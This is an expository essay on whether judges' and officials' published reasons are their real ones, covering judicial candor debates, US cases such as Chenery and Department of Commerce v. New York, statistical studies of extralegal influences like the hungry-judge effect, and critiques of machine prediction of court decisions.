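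The arbiter's published reasons can also be separated from his real ones. Suppose the dictionary persuaded him and he cited it. If company B had bribed him instead, he could have cited the same dictionary, and the arguments in the right-hand column would be no better or worse. Wasserstrom's reply is strongest here, because anyone can assess those arguments without knowing why the arbiter ruled as he did.

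The processes are much harder to separate. Silveira imagines a husband, John, who feels too lazy to go to a party with his wife. He tells her, truthfully, that they are short of money and would have to pay a babysitter. Laziness was his reason for staying at home, but he may have made up his mind only when he thought of the babysitter, because he knew he would have to tell his wife something. Judges also know they will have to justify their decisions to others, so Silveira thinks a judge should stop searching for an answer only when she has found reasons she can give in public.

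The arbiter's search was thorough. He asked whether "occupant" was the right issue, and set aside questions he did not need to answer, such as the extent of the woman's injuries. He compared the statute with the insurers' agreement, consulted legal reference works and found a dictionary that defined an occupant as someone who "resides or is in a place". He then checked whether the courts had given the word a wider meaning and how other Canadian provinces defined it. He concluded that the woman was not an occupant. Silveira argues that this decision is better justified than the same decision would have been without the search.

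One could object that the arguments the arbiter's search turned up would be just as good if he had found them by luck. This is true of the dictionary definition, because the insurers can look it up themselves. But if he had written that he found no case in which a court gave "occupant" a wider meaning, how much weight that statement deserves would depend on how hard he had looked, and an arbiter whom company B had bribed would have had a good reason to stop looking early.

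## Whether published reasons must be the real ones in ethics and in law

If a bribed arbiter cuts his search short and then writes that he found no case against his reading, he misleads the insurers even if no such case exists. Almost everyone who writes about *judicial candor*, a judge's openness about the reasons he or she relied on, would condemn him, but they disagree about what a judge owes beyond honesty. American courts have set different rules for judges, government agencies, police officers and employers.

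### How much honesty requires

In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) calls a speaker sincere if she means to say what she says and believes it. This rules out lying but still allows a lot of deception. In a story Schwartzman retells, St Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He truthfully answered, "Not far away," and rowed past them.

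Some writers therefore use "candor" for a stricter standard, under which a judge may not knowingly leave readers with a false impression. Others use it for a much broader duty to disclose everything the judge considers relevant to the decision. Schwartzman imagines a judge who sits with two colleagues and agrees with them about who should win. He thinks either of two legal grounds would be enough, and he prefers the one that would extend the law in a direction he likes. His colleagues think that ground is wrong, so he writes a unanimous opinion on the other and never mentions the one he prefers. He believes what he wrote and has misled nobody about the court's ground, but he has not disclosed everything he considered relevant.

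Schwartzman thinks this judge has done his duty. Schwartzman's principle requires a judge to publish at least one reason that she believes is sufficient to justify the decision, and forbids her to assert any reason that she believes is insufficient. The ban prevents her from hiding her sincere reason among arguments she thinks are worthless. Lawyers call an argument added only for bulk a makeweight, and Krotoszynski (2022), in *On the Importance of Being Earnest*, contrasts the dangers of makeweights with the virtues of candor.

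### The case for candor

In the classic defence, *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987), the law professor David Shapiro argued that candor restrains judges' power and helps the public trust them. But he did not ask for full disclosure, which he thought would require an endless series of "deeper" explanations. He objected only when judges wrote or supported statements they did not believe, or left something out knowing that the omission would mislead.

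Schwartzman wanted a defence that did not depend on predictions about public trust. Officials will use force if necessary to carry out a court's ruling, so he argues that judges owe the people subject to it reasons those people could in principle understand and accept. But a judge cannot tell on her own whether her reasons are good enough, so she has to publish them for others to look for mistakes. If she publishes reasons she does not believe, readers cannot test the ones she does.

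Litigants seem to want reasons. Schwartzman quotes Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge in Washington, who reported that her court promised an immediate decision to parties willing to go without an opinion. In her nearly five years there, no one had accepted.

Golding had objected that whether a decision is justifiable depends on how well the judge has reasoned it, not on her sincerity. Schwartzman concedes that an insincere judge may give a good justification and a sincere one a bad one, but replies that a judge is less likely to give sufficient reasons if she does not believe them. This is probably true of most people, but it is a weak reply if Posner is right that a competent judge can argue either side well. The argument about scrutiny is better, because even a skilful judge can be wrong about the reasons she keeps to herself.

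Still, Schwartzman's principle does not help the prisoner whom the parole judge disliked. The principle requires her to believe that her reasons are sufficient, which she can do even when something else determined her decision. She did believe it, and if the law allowed her to either grant or refuse parole, she was right.

### The case for exceptions

In 1995 the law professor Scott Idleman argued that judges must weigh candor against other things courts need, such as public confidence and good relations among colleagues. Candor could, for example, include insulting a colleague in an opinion. Schwartzman answers that no sensible duty of candor requires insults, and that a judge who cannot sincerely sign an opinion can write her own. He also finds little evidence that sincere disagreement damages courts, but he admits that the practical arguments on both sides, including the claim that candor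 builds trust, are speculative.

The political scientist Martin Shapiro wrote more bluntly in 1994 that courts must always deny the political power they exercise, so lying is in the nature of their work. Iuliano (2018), in *The Supreme Court's Noble Lie*, also thinks the justices mislead the public to protect the Court's legitimacy, but he considers this incompatible with the American constitutional system and wants them to stop.

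A harder case is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in schools. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (Fallon, 2017) cites historical evidence that Justice Stanley Reed still believed the decision was wrong and joined the opinion only so that the Court could be unanimous. Many people who dislike judicial dishonesty will be glad he joined it. In the subtitle of *Sincerity and Reason-Giving*, Cohen (2010) asks the general question of when legal decision makers may lie.

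Fallon accepts that judges may sometimes publish reasons that are not their real ones. During segregation, some state courts used procedural rules to avoid hearing Black defendants' claims under federal law, even when the defendant faced execution. The Supreme Court sometimes took such cases on very doubtful legal grounds. The legal scholar Henry Hart said of one of them that "sometimes, you just have to do the right thing", and Fallon agrees. His exception applies only when a judge needs a bad argument to prevent a very grave injustice, so it would not cover a judge who merely wanted to spare a colleague's feelings.

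### Obligations and ideals

Fallon's main proposal is to separate the candor that judges must show from an ideal that even the best of them often miss. When a judge writes for herself, she must use only arguments she believes valid, never deliberately mislead, and try to help an informed reader understand how she could think her reasons adequate. Falling short of this is a serious fault. To meet the ideal, she would also disclose the moral and policy judgments that influenced her and face the difficult questions in the case.

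Fallon is more lenient than Schwartzman about joint opinions. He allows a judge to sign an opinion containing arguments she thinks weak or even fallacious, as long as it also contains arguments she thinks adequate. Schwartzman would require her to refuse to sign the part she rejects.

One of Fallon's examples is *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a Supreme Court case about sex discrimination. Justice William Brennan wanted courts to review laws that classify people by sex as strictly as those that classify people by race. He could not get a majority for this, so he settled for a less strict test and wrote that earlier cases had established it, though none had stated it. Fallon thinks Brennan misled no one, because lawyers know that judges read precedents with a purpose in mind. But this defence works only for expert readers, since a member of the public who took Brennan's statement literally would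 have a false idea of where the test came from.

### Sincere and mistaken

A judge can meet all of Fallon's obligations and still be wrong about why she decided as she did. Fallon does not require her to disclose what really moved her, partly because she may not know. In what psychologists call *motivated reasoning*, people's wishes and biases affect how they process arguments and evidence, often unconsciously. Schwartzman likewise counts a person as sincere if she says what she thinks she believes, even if she subconsciously believes the opposite. David Shapiro left self-deception out of his inquiry.

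Even Fallon's ideal judge need not report a passing thought that one of the parties is obnoxious, provided she has dismissed it as irrelevant. This is sensible if she really has dismissed it. But the parole judge might have noticed that the man was surly, resolved to ignore it, and still refused him parole partly because of it. She would then leave his manner out of her opinion, believing it had not influenced her.

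Frank urged judges to examine themselves more closely. In *Beyond Candor*, Altman (1990) suggests instead that perhaps judges should be candid but not introspective. Suppose a judge believes, a little too simply, that she decides almost every case by following the law, and her self-respect depends on this. On Altman's account, she may then try harder to follow the law than she would if she saw clearly how much freedom she had, so her false belief could become partly true.

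He illustrates this with a child trapped under a tree too heavy for three adults to lift. A couple comes by looking for their daughter Anne, who is safe elsewhere. If they believed the trapped child was Anne, panic might give them the strength to lift the tree. Their mistake would do good, but telling them about it would destroy the effect. Judges who read Altman and believed him would likewise lose the benefit of their mistaken belief.

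Altman suggests only that this may be the least bad option. Its weakness is that the belief that makes a judge try to follow the law also gives her less reason to suspect she has failed. Whether the belief prevents more bias than it hides is an empirical question.

### Holding agencies to what they wrote

Fallon notes that no statute punishes judges for a lack of candor. Courts have developed firmer rules for government agencies, whose decisions they review. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission refused to let them exchange these shares for stock in the new company, though other holders could. It relied on what it took to be established court rulings about the duties of people in positions of trust, and did not accuse the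 managers of fraud.

The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not go that far. The Commission's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganisations supported the order anyway, but the Court would not uphold the order on a ground the Commission had not relied on when it acted. The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result, this time citing its experience, and in 1947 the Court upheld that decision.

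Appeal courts are more lenient with trial judges than with agencies. If a trial judge reaches the right result for a wrong reason, an appeal court can generally affirm it for a better one. The Supreme Court explained in *Chenery* that an appeal court can answer a question of law itself, but Congress had left the choice of policy to the Commission, and judges who supplied a policy reason would be making that choice in its place.

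*Chenery* therefore concerns the reasons an agency stated, whether or not they actually led to its decision. Nobody established that experience had persuaded the commissioners the second time, and a sceptic could say they had only looked for a justification that would survive judicial review.

*United States v. Morgan* (1941) made it hard to find out whether an official's published reasons were the real ones. The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The sellers' agents challenged his order, and their lawyers questioned him at length in court about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. The Supreme Court held that he should never have had to answer. It compared him to a judge, whom litigants may not question about how he reached his judgment. In 1971 the Court allowed such questioning when there is a strong showing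 of bad faith or improper behaviour.

### A contrived reason and a late one

The Court found such an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask everyone in the 2020 census whether they were citizens. He said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Emails and officials' testimony suggested otherwise. Ross had wanted the question from about the time he took office. His staff had looked for another department to request it and tried two other offices without success before the Justice Department agreed.

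Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the evidence before Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could have supported adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census. A majority still rejected Ross's explanation as contrived and sent the matter back to the agency, and the government soon dropped the question. The majority's objection comes close to the legal realists' complaint that judges reach decisions on other grounds and then write reasons to justify them. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

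Roberts still accepted that officials often have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and that this does not invalidate a decision. The Court did not identify Ross's real reason. It had earlier blocked an attempt to question him under oath, so the case rested on what other people had said and written.

A year later, *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* dealt with reasons given too late. In 2017 the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay and work. She relied on the Attorney General's opinion that DACA was unlawful. When a court asked for a fuller explanation, her successor left the decision in place and added new policy reasons.

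The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to consider the new reasons. It found the original explanation inadequate because the acting head had not considered ending the work permits while keeping the protection from deportation, or how much people relied on the programme. The department could still end DACA by making a new decision. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the ban on late reasons should apply to lawyers in court, not to the head of the department.

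The majority's rule makes sense if one purpose of requiring reasons is to make officials think before they act, because a reason written nine months later cannot have made the original decision more careful. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) finds that most of the legal purposes of giving reasons depend on how doing so affects a human decision-maker.

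Courts may also ask whether better reasoning would have changed the result. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration had told makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids that their marketing plans would be critical, then rejected their products without evaluating the plans. The agency said that evaluating them would not have changed the result. The Supreme Court unanimously told the lower court to reconsider whether the error was harmless.

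### Looking for the motive

In discrimination cases, courts try to find the decision-maker's real reason. Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas and later applied to work there again. The company rejected him, citing his part in a protest that had blocked roads to its plant. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could lawfully refuse to rehire someone for this, but that Green must have a chance to prove that the reason was a *pretext*, a cover for the real one. He might show, for example, that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparable.

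This comparison is a rough way of rerunning the decision with a different applicant. It also lets the worker begin a case without proving what was in the manager's mind. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues explain in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) that someone alleging discrimination must usually produce some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to explain itself. In some areas, including employment and jury selection, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or sex can be enough. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court unanimously held that workers from majority groups need no extra evidence to bring such a claim.

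The clearest case about the reasons a decision-maker actually acted on is *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995). A newspaper dismissed Christine McKennon, who was 62, and she sued for age discrimination. During the lawsuit, the paper learned that she had copied confidential documents and said it would have dismissed her for that alone. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that this was reason enough, but held that the paper could not have acted on something it did not yet know. The discovery could reduce what she recovered but not defeat her claim.

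Motives can also be mixed. Since 1991 a worker has been able to prove a violation of the main federal employment statute by showing that race or sex was one motivating factor among several. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, she cannot get damages or her job back. Congress treated the bad motive as wrong in itself but made the main remedies depend on whether that motive changed the outcome.

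Courts look for motives in the same way when officials may have punished someone for protected speech. In September 2025 Allison Burroughs, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the government had used antisemitism as a "smokescreen" when it cut off more than $2 billion in research funding to Harvard, and that it had retaliated against the university for rejecting its demands. The government appealed.

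### When courts ask for the real reason

In employment and free speech cases, the law forbids certain reasons but leaves the decider free to reach the same result for others. A private employer in most American states may dismiss someone for almost any reason, so a respectable justification is easy to find and is weak evidence of the real reason. In *Chenery*, the law named no forbidden reason. The Commission was entitled to make a policy choice, and the Court wanted a defensible explanation of that choice from the Commission itself.

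Courts may ignore someone's reasons when the law concerns only what that person did. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a manufacturer whose defective product injures a customer can be liable regardless of how it chose the design.

An officer's motive can matter to one legal challenge to a stop but not to another. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes officers in Washington stopped a truck for traffic offences and saw bags of crack cocaine inside. The driver and passenger, who were Black, argued that the traffic offences were a pretext for a drug search. The Supreme Court held that the stop was a reasonable seizure, whatever the officers' motives, because they had good grounds to believe the driver had broken traffic law. It added that people could still challenge racially selective enforcement under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, where motive would matter.

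Courts treat legislatures similarly. When a law draws an ordinary economic distinction, the government may defend it with any plausible purpose, even one no legislator had in mind. But when Virginia defended its exclusion of women from a state military college in 1996, the Supreme Court required a genuine justification, not one invented for the lawsuit.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that people who demand an explanation from a human decision-maker typically want to know whether and how particular factors affected the outcome. This fits discrimination cases well but *Chenery* less so, because a court can find an agency's stated ground inadequate without finding out what influenced the officials.

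Judges are harder to investigate than other decision-makers because litigants cannot question them about their thinking, so courts often look at a judge's circumstances instead. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the head of a coal company had spent $3 million to help elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court while the company was preparing to appeal a $50 million verdict. The judge refused to step aside and joined the 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict. The US Supreme Court held that the risk of bias was too great for him to take part, without deciding whether he was actually biased.

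The prisoner could make little use of these rules. If he suspected that the parole judge had refused him because of his race, he would have a recognised claim, though he would need evidence for it. But a dislike of surly men is not a legally forbidden motive, and the judge's circumstances would not have required her to step aside.

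## Statistical studies of outside influences on real rulings

Nobody can rerun a parole hearing, but a researcher with hundreds of rulings can do something similar by comparing groups of cases that are alike except for an *extralegal factor*, an influence to which the law gives no weight. If the groups' results differ, that factor probably changed some of them. The difficulty is making sure that the groups are otherwise alike.

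### The hungry judges

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, tested the saying that justice is what the judge ate for breakfast. They collected 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months. Each judge sat on a parole board with a criminologist and a social worker, who advised the judge, and spent about six minutes on each case. Most of the prisoners asked for parole, and the rest asked for something smaller, such as a move to another prison. Two meal breaks divided each judge's day into three sessions.

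At the start of a session, the judges granted about 65 percent of requests. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65 percent after the break. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the offence, the time served, earlier prison terms and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. They suggested that judges tire of making decisions and fall back on the easiest one, leaving the prisoner where he is. Granting a request took longer than refusing one (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and produced a longer written decision. But the researchers did not measure tiredness and could not separate the effects of food, rest and a better mood.

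The written refusals averaged 47 words, which leaves little room for reasons. The judges do not seem to have been hiding anything. When the researchers described three possible patterns to 16 board members, 15 said that the order of cases made no difference, and nobody chose the pattern in the data. If the effect was real, it influenced the rulings without being a reason for them, and the people in the room had not noticed it.

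The fall to nearly zero is the most quoted result but also the least reliable, because sessions varied in length and few cases came very late in a session. The published graph covers the first 95 percent of the cases in each session. When only the first 80 percent are included, the drop is about 45 percentage points.

### Lawyers, long cases and the lunch break

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in the same year that the order of cases was not random. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Prisoners without a lawyer won 15 percent of the time and those with one won 35 percent, according to their figures as quoted in Chatziathanasiou's *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022). The success rate would therefore fall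 during a session even if the judge never tired. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

Danziger and his colleagues replied that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings when they repeated the analysis with legal representation included. Chatziathanasiou points out that they did not say whether the effect had become smaller. But the gap between prisoners with and without lawyers is too small to explain the whole pattern. Even if every prisoner heard early had a lawyer and every prisoner heard late had none, the rate of favorable rulings would fall only from 35 to 15 percent.

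Glöckner (2016) offers a less obvious explanation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. He simulated a judge who makes no errors and never gets tired. He gave her 10,000 cases in random order, 36 percent of which deserved a favourable ruling, and made the favourable ones take longer, as they had in Israel. She works in one-hour sessions. If she can see that the next case would run past the hour, she takes her break first.

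With five minutes left in a session, this judge has time for 46 percent of the unfavourable cases but only 12 percent of the favourable ones. About one in eight of the cases she can still start will therefore end in a favourable ruling, compared with more than a third of all cases. She puts off the long favourable cases, which raises the rate of favourable rulings at the start of the next session. In the simulation, that rate fell from about 45 percent to nearly zero.

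The scheduling explanation requires judges to be able to estimate how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and his colleagues reported that judges knew nothing about the next case in advance. When Glöckner removed this foresight in his simulation, the pattern disappeared. A drop of roughly 15 points returned when he made rulings slightly similar to the ones before them and, like the original researchers, cut the last 5 percent of cases from each session. He estimated that scheduling could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, but it could not easily explain why judges were so generous first thing in the morning.

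### Newer evidence on breaks

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes two of the original researchers, analyses newly collected data on 804 rulings by the same parole boards from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The share of prisoners released fell from 60 percent at the start of a session to around 30 percent late in it, about half the drop found in the original study. Prisoners heard late in a session were again less likely to have lawyers, but the decline appeared among prisoners with and without lawyers.

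The team also tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges were postponing long cases until after the break, the first cases of a session should have taken longer than the last, but they did not. Leaving out the first three or the last three cases of each session reduced the effect but did not remove it. These results are fairly good evidence that order matters on these boards. However, the researchers signed a confidentiality agreement that prevents them from sharing the data, so others cannot easily check the result.

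American judges seem to be much less sensitive to breaks. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, examined 96,318 hearings in which 41 judges in a large city decided whether to release defendants before trial without conditions. The court scheduled lunch and dinner at fixed times, so judges had less freedom to time their breaks around particular cases. Adjusted for differences between the cases, release rates fell by about 6 percentage points in the hours before each meal. If food and rest restored the judges' patience, the rates should have risen again after the meal, but they did not.

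Despite these doubts, people often cite the Israeli study to argue for using AI in court, because machines do not get hungry. Chatziathanasiou warns that this argument exaggerates the faults of judges, damages trust in courts and makes almost any replacement look good. If Israeli legislators had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, he argues, they would have taken on new risks without fixing an existing problem. His conclusion that there is no hungry judge effect looks too strong given the 2025 results, but even a real effect of case order would be a better argument for more breaks than for an algorithm.

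### The applicant before

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for this fallacy among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. A gambler commits it by thinking that black is due after a roulette wheel has stopped on red five times. Similarly, a judge who expects a mixture of strong and weak asylum claims may become suspicious when several strong ones arrive in a row, although the strength of one claim is no evidence about the next.

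Across about 150,000 American asylum decisions, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous case than if they had denied it. When Chen and colleagues left out judges with extreme grant rates and compared only consecutive cases of the same type on the same day, the difference grew to 3.3 points. After two grants in a row, judges were about 5.5 points less likely to grant the next application than after two denials.

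This result is harder to attribute to case order than the parole study's. If a court groups similar cases together, consecutive rulings should tend to agree, but these judges tended to alternate. The effect was stronger among moderate and less experienced judges. Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong claim makes the next one look weak. A judge influenced in this way would be sincere in writing that the second claim was weak.

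### Football and heat

Football results are a useful test because a judge cannot influence them and they have nothing to do with the defendant. *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) studied every juvenile court decision in one American state from 1996 to 2012. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after a prominent college team lost a game it was expected to win. Unexpected wins made no difference, nor did losses in games that were expected to be close. Black defendants received most of the extra time.

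One study found that juveniles in Louisiana received longer sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team. ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds*, which covered an earlier version of the paper, reported that sentences averaged 513 days, including probation, and were about 35 days longer after an upset. The study included 8,200 sentences from 207 judges, according to the legal news site Above the Law, but only 14 upsets, as the think tank FEE noted. All the sentences in the week after an upset followed the same game, so anything else unusual about a few of those weeks could distort the result.

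In a 2019 study of 207,000 cases, Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported that American immigration judges granted fewer applications on hot days. In his 2020 comment, *No, Judges Are Not Influenced by Outdoor Temperature (or Other Weather)*, the Harvard law professor Holger Spamann corrected errors in the data and enlarged the sample, and the effect disappeared.

The temperature study contained an error despite its large sample, and a large sample doesn't rule out chance findings either. Researchers can use court records to test any number of irrelevant factors. Meier and colleagues cite studies reporting that judges are more lenient on a defendant's birthday and impose longer sentences on defendants who share their first initial. If researchers test 20 factors that have no effect, on average one will appear to have an effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and readers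 are more likely to hear about that one than the other 19.

### Which judge hears the case

The largest differences are between judges. Where a court assigns cases at random, each judge should receive a similar mix of cases over time, so large differences in their rulings must come mostly from the judges. Jaya Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues found in 2007 that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami had an 88 percent chance of success before one judge and a 5 percent chance before another in the same building. Rachlinski and Wistrich's 2017 review, *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reports that American judges also differ in the criminal sentences they impose, even under detailed federal guidelines.

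A gap like the one in Miami does not show that either judge was prejudiced. One may have read the legal definition of a refugee strictly and the other generously, and each may have said so in every opinion. Their published reasons would then be their real ones, but an applicant's future would still depend on which judge was randomly assigned to the case.

Randomly assigning cases to judges can also help detect bias. In Cook County, Illinois, David Abrams and his colleagues found that courts sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white ones. That gap alone could reflect differences between the cases, but it was much larger for some judges than for others, even though cases were assigned at random. Rachlinski and Wistrich interpret the study as showing that some judges treated defendants of different races differently and many did not.

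The sex of judges' children provides a similar natural experiment, since parents do not usually choose it. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a 2015 study by Adam Glynn and Maya Sen, who found that federal judges with at least one daughter were 7 percent more likely to vote for the woman bringing a case about a gender-related issue, such as sexual harassment. In other cases, having a daughter made no difference. Perhaps these judges had learned something from their daughters that helped them understand the evidence. If so, it is debatable whether the influence was improper.

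### Political attitudes on the Supreme Court

Political scientists have studied the US Supreme Court more than any other court. According to the *attitudinal model*, which Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth developed most fully, the justices vote largely according to their political preferences. They can do this because they serve for life, no higher court reviews their decisions, and they mostly choose cases in which the law supports both sides.

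To test this, researchers need a measure of a justice's politics that does not come from the votes they want to explain. In 1989 Segal and Albert Cover scored each justice on how liberal or conservative newspaper editorial writers had considered them before confirmation. The correlation between these scores and the justices' later votes in civil liberties cases was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept, based on the many later studies, that political beliefs influence judges, and Chatziathanasiou considers this research much more robust than the work on hunger, sleep and sport.

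This correlation is good evidence against the strictest formalism, at least for that court. It is weaker evidence that the justices' opinions conceal their real reasons. If a justice believes that the Constitution gives the police wide powers, newspapers may call her a conservative, and she may vote as one and explain that belief in her opinions. The same correlation would appear if she cared only about helping the police and worked out the legal argument afterward, so we cannot distinguish the two cases from votes and editorials alone.

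The Supreme Court is also unusual. Rachlinski and Wistrich note that more than 80 percent of cases end in the trial court, where some studies find that politics has a more mixed influence. Among federal judges, politics matters most in the cases where one would expect it to, such as disputes over whether new electoral boundaries weaken minority voters' influence.

### From averages to single cases

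Suppose the 2025 parole figures are right, that moving a hundred prisoners from the start of the session to the end reduces the number released from 60 to 30, and that no prisoner benefits from a later hearing. Then 30 of the hundred would be released whenever they were heard, 40 would be refused whenever they were heard, and 30 would be refused only because they were heard late. If all hundred are heard late, the judges write 70 refusals. The judges may have given complete reasons in 40 of these, but in the other 30 they left out the effect of the late hearing, and the statistics can't show which 30 those are.

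The figures also don't show that any of those 30 opinions is unsound. If the law left the judge free to grant or refuse parole, her refusal late in the session may be as defensible as a release would have been early on. The law could still be determinate, although Danziger and colleagues thought their findings supported the view that it is not. Tired people also make more mistakes in arithmetic, where there is only one right answer. Someone would have to read the files to find out whether the late refusals were permissible choices or legal errors.

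An outside influence may also work through the stated reasons instead of replacing them. A tired judge, for example, might read a rehabilitation plan more suspiciously and refuse parole because she thinks the plan is weak. Daniel Chen's *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* suggests that irrelevant factors have more influence when a judge has only weak preferences about the legally relevant ones. This would fit the finding that moderate asylum judges were more prone to the gambler's fallacy. It also suggests that small influences matter most in close cases.

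An average can hide an influence on rulings. If some judges are harsher toward surly prisoners because they dislike them, while others are more lenient in an effort to be fair, the two effects may cancel out. The choice of comparison also matters. Danziger and colleagues found no significant difference between Jewish and Arab prisoners, whereas *Access to Justice via Parole*, a study of 2,361 Israeli cases, found lower odds of parole for the minority group after accounting for other factors. Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that no study gives a usable estimate of how many cases are distorted by politics, prejudice or other errors of judgment.

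The US Supreme Court considered statistical evidence of racial bias in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjusting for many other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Court assumed the study was valid but ruled against him, five to four, because he had not proved that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

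## What machine prediction of court decisions shows about judges' reasons

Some writers have treated the success of programs that predict individual rulings as evidence for legal realism. Suppose a program correctly predicts nine in ten of a judge's parole rulings using only each prisoner's age, offence and prison, with no access to statutes, precedents or the lawyers' arguments. The arguments in the judge's opinions may then not be what decides her cases.

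Much depends on where the program's inputs came from, and on how often a simple guess would have been right.

### Forecasting the US Supreme Court

The best early evidence comes from the Supreme Court Forecasting Project, which Theodore Ruger and his colleagues described in 2004. They compared legal experts' predictions for the Court's 2002 term with those of a statistical model. The model used six facts about each case: which appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the party appealing had called a law or practice unconstitutional. From 628 earlier rulings by the same nine justices, the researchers derived a short series of yes-or-no questions for each justice. In cases they expected to divide the Court, for example, the first question for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor was whether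 the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the model predicted that she would vote to reverse.

The model predicted 75 percent of the outcomes correctly and leading academics predicted 59 percent, according to Legal Futures' *The robot judge*. The researchers recorded the predictions before the Court ruled. But the experts predicted the votes of individual justices about as well as the model did. The model also had some legal information, since its inputs included the area of law and the constitutional claim, which are part of what the justices have to consider.

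In 2017 Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman extended this approach to about 28,000 rulings made between 1816 and 2015. They used a *random forest*, which combines the answers of many such series of questions. They trained it only on terms before the one it was predicting. Its inputs came from a database where experts had coded the parties, the issue, the lower court and other features of each case. It predicted 70 percent of outcomes correctly.

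That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The Court chooses most of its cases, often because it suspects that the lower court was wrong, so the party appealing usually wins. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, reports that always betting on that party would be right nearly 68 percent of the time. That figure does not cover the full two centuries that Katz and his colleagues studied, so it is not an exact benchmark for their model. In their own comparison, the model beat a simple rule fitted to the past century's results by nearly five percentage points.

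People who can follow the legal arguments may predict rulings better than models that do not use them. Katz and his colleagues also studied an online game in which players predict the Court's rulings. By combining the players' predictions, they got 80.8 percent of about 450 cases right. The models were tested on a different set of cases, so this does not prove that the arguments helped. But it does mean that the models' success is not evidence that the arguments are useless for prediction.

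### Predicting a ruling from the court's own account

The study that did most to revive the realist claim was *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016). The court hears complaints that governments have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues trained a classifier on 584 cases, in half of which the court had found a violation. The classifier used short sequences of words from the court's judgments and "topics", groups of words that tend to occur together. It was right 79 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

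The facts section of a judgment best predicted the outcome. Aletras and colleagues called this consistent with legal realism, the view that judges respond largely to the facts. Scottish Legal News' *Algorithm correctly predicts outcome of 79 per cent of human rights cases* went further and reported that the judges seemed to be realists rather than formalists. But a formalist judge also responds to facts. Even if she applies a ban on torture mechanically, her decision will depend on whether the police beat the prisoner.

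A more basic problem with the study is that the court wrote the statements of fact as part of its judgments, after it had decided. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain why these statements are a poor substitute for what the parties knew beforehand. The two sides usually give different accounts, witnesses change their stories, and the court has to decide whom to believe. It then reports only the facts that matter under the legal rules it considers relevant. A classifier using such a text may be detecting the justification of a ruling instead of forecasting the ruling.

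Computer scientists call this *leakage*, because the question already contains information about the answer. It does not show that judges distort the facts. A judge who chose her result first might describe the facts to suit it, but a judge who followed the law faithfully would also leave out facts the law made irrelevant. A classifier could work out the result from either judge's statement of facts.

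Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, separate three tasks that researchers had all called prediction. In *outcome identification*, a program finds the result in a text that states it. In *outcome-based categorisation*, it sorts judgments by result using other parts of the text, such as the facts. In *outcome forecasting*, it uses only material that existed before the court decided. By these definitions, Aletras and colleagues and most other researchers were categorising judgments. Of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed, only 12 used data suitable for forecasting, and those reported scores between 56 and 79 percent.

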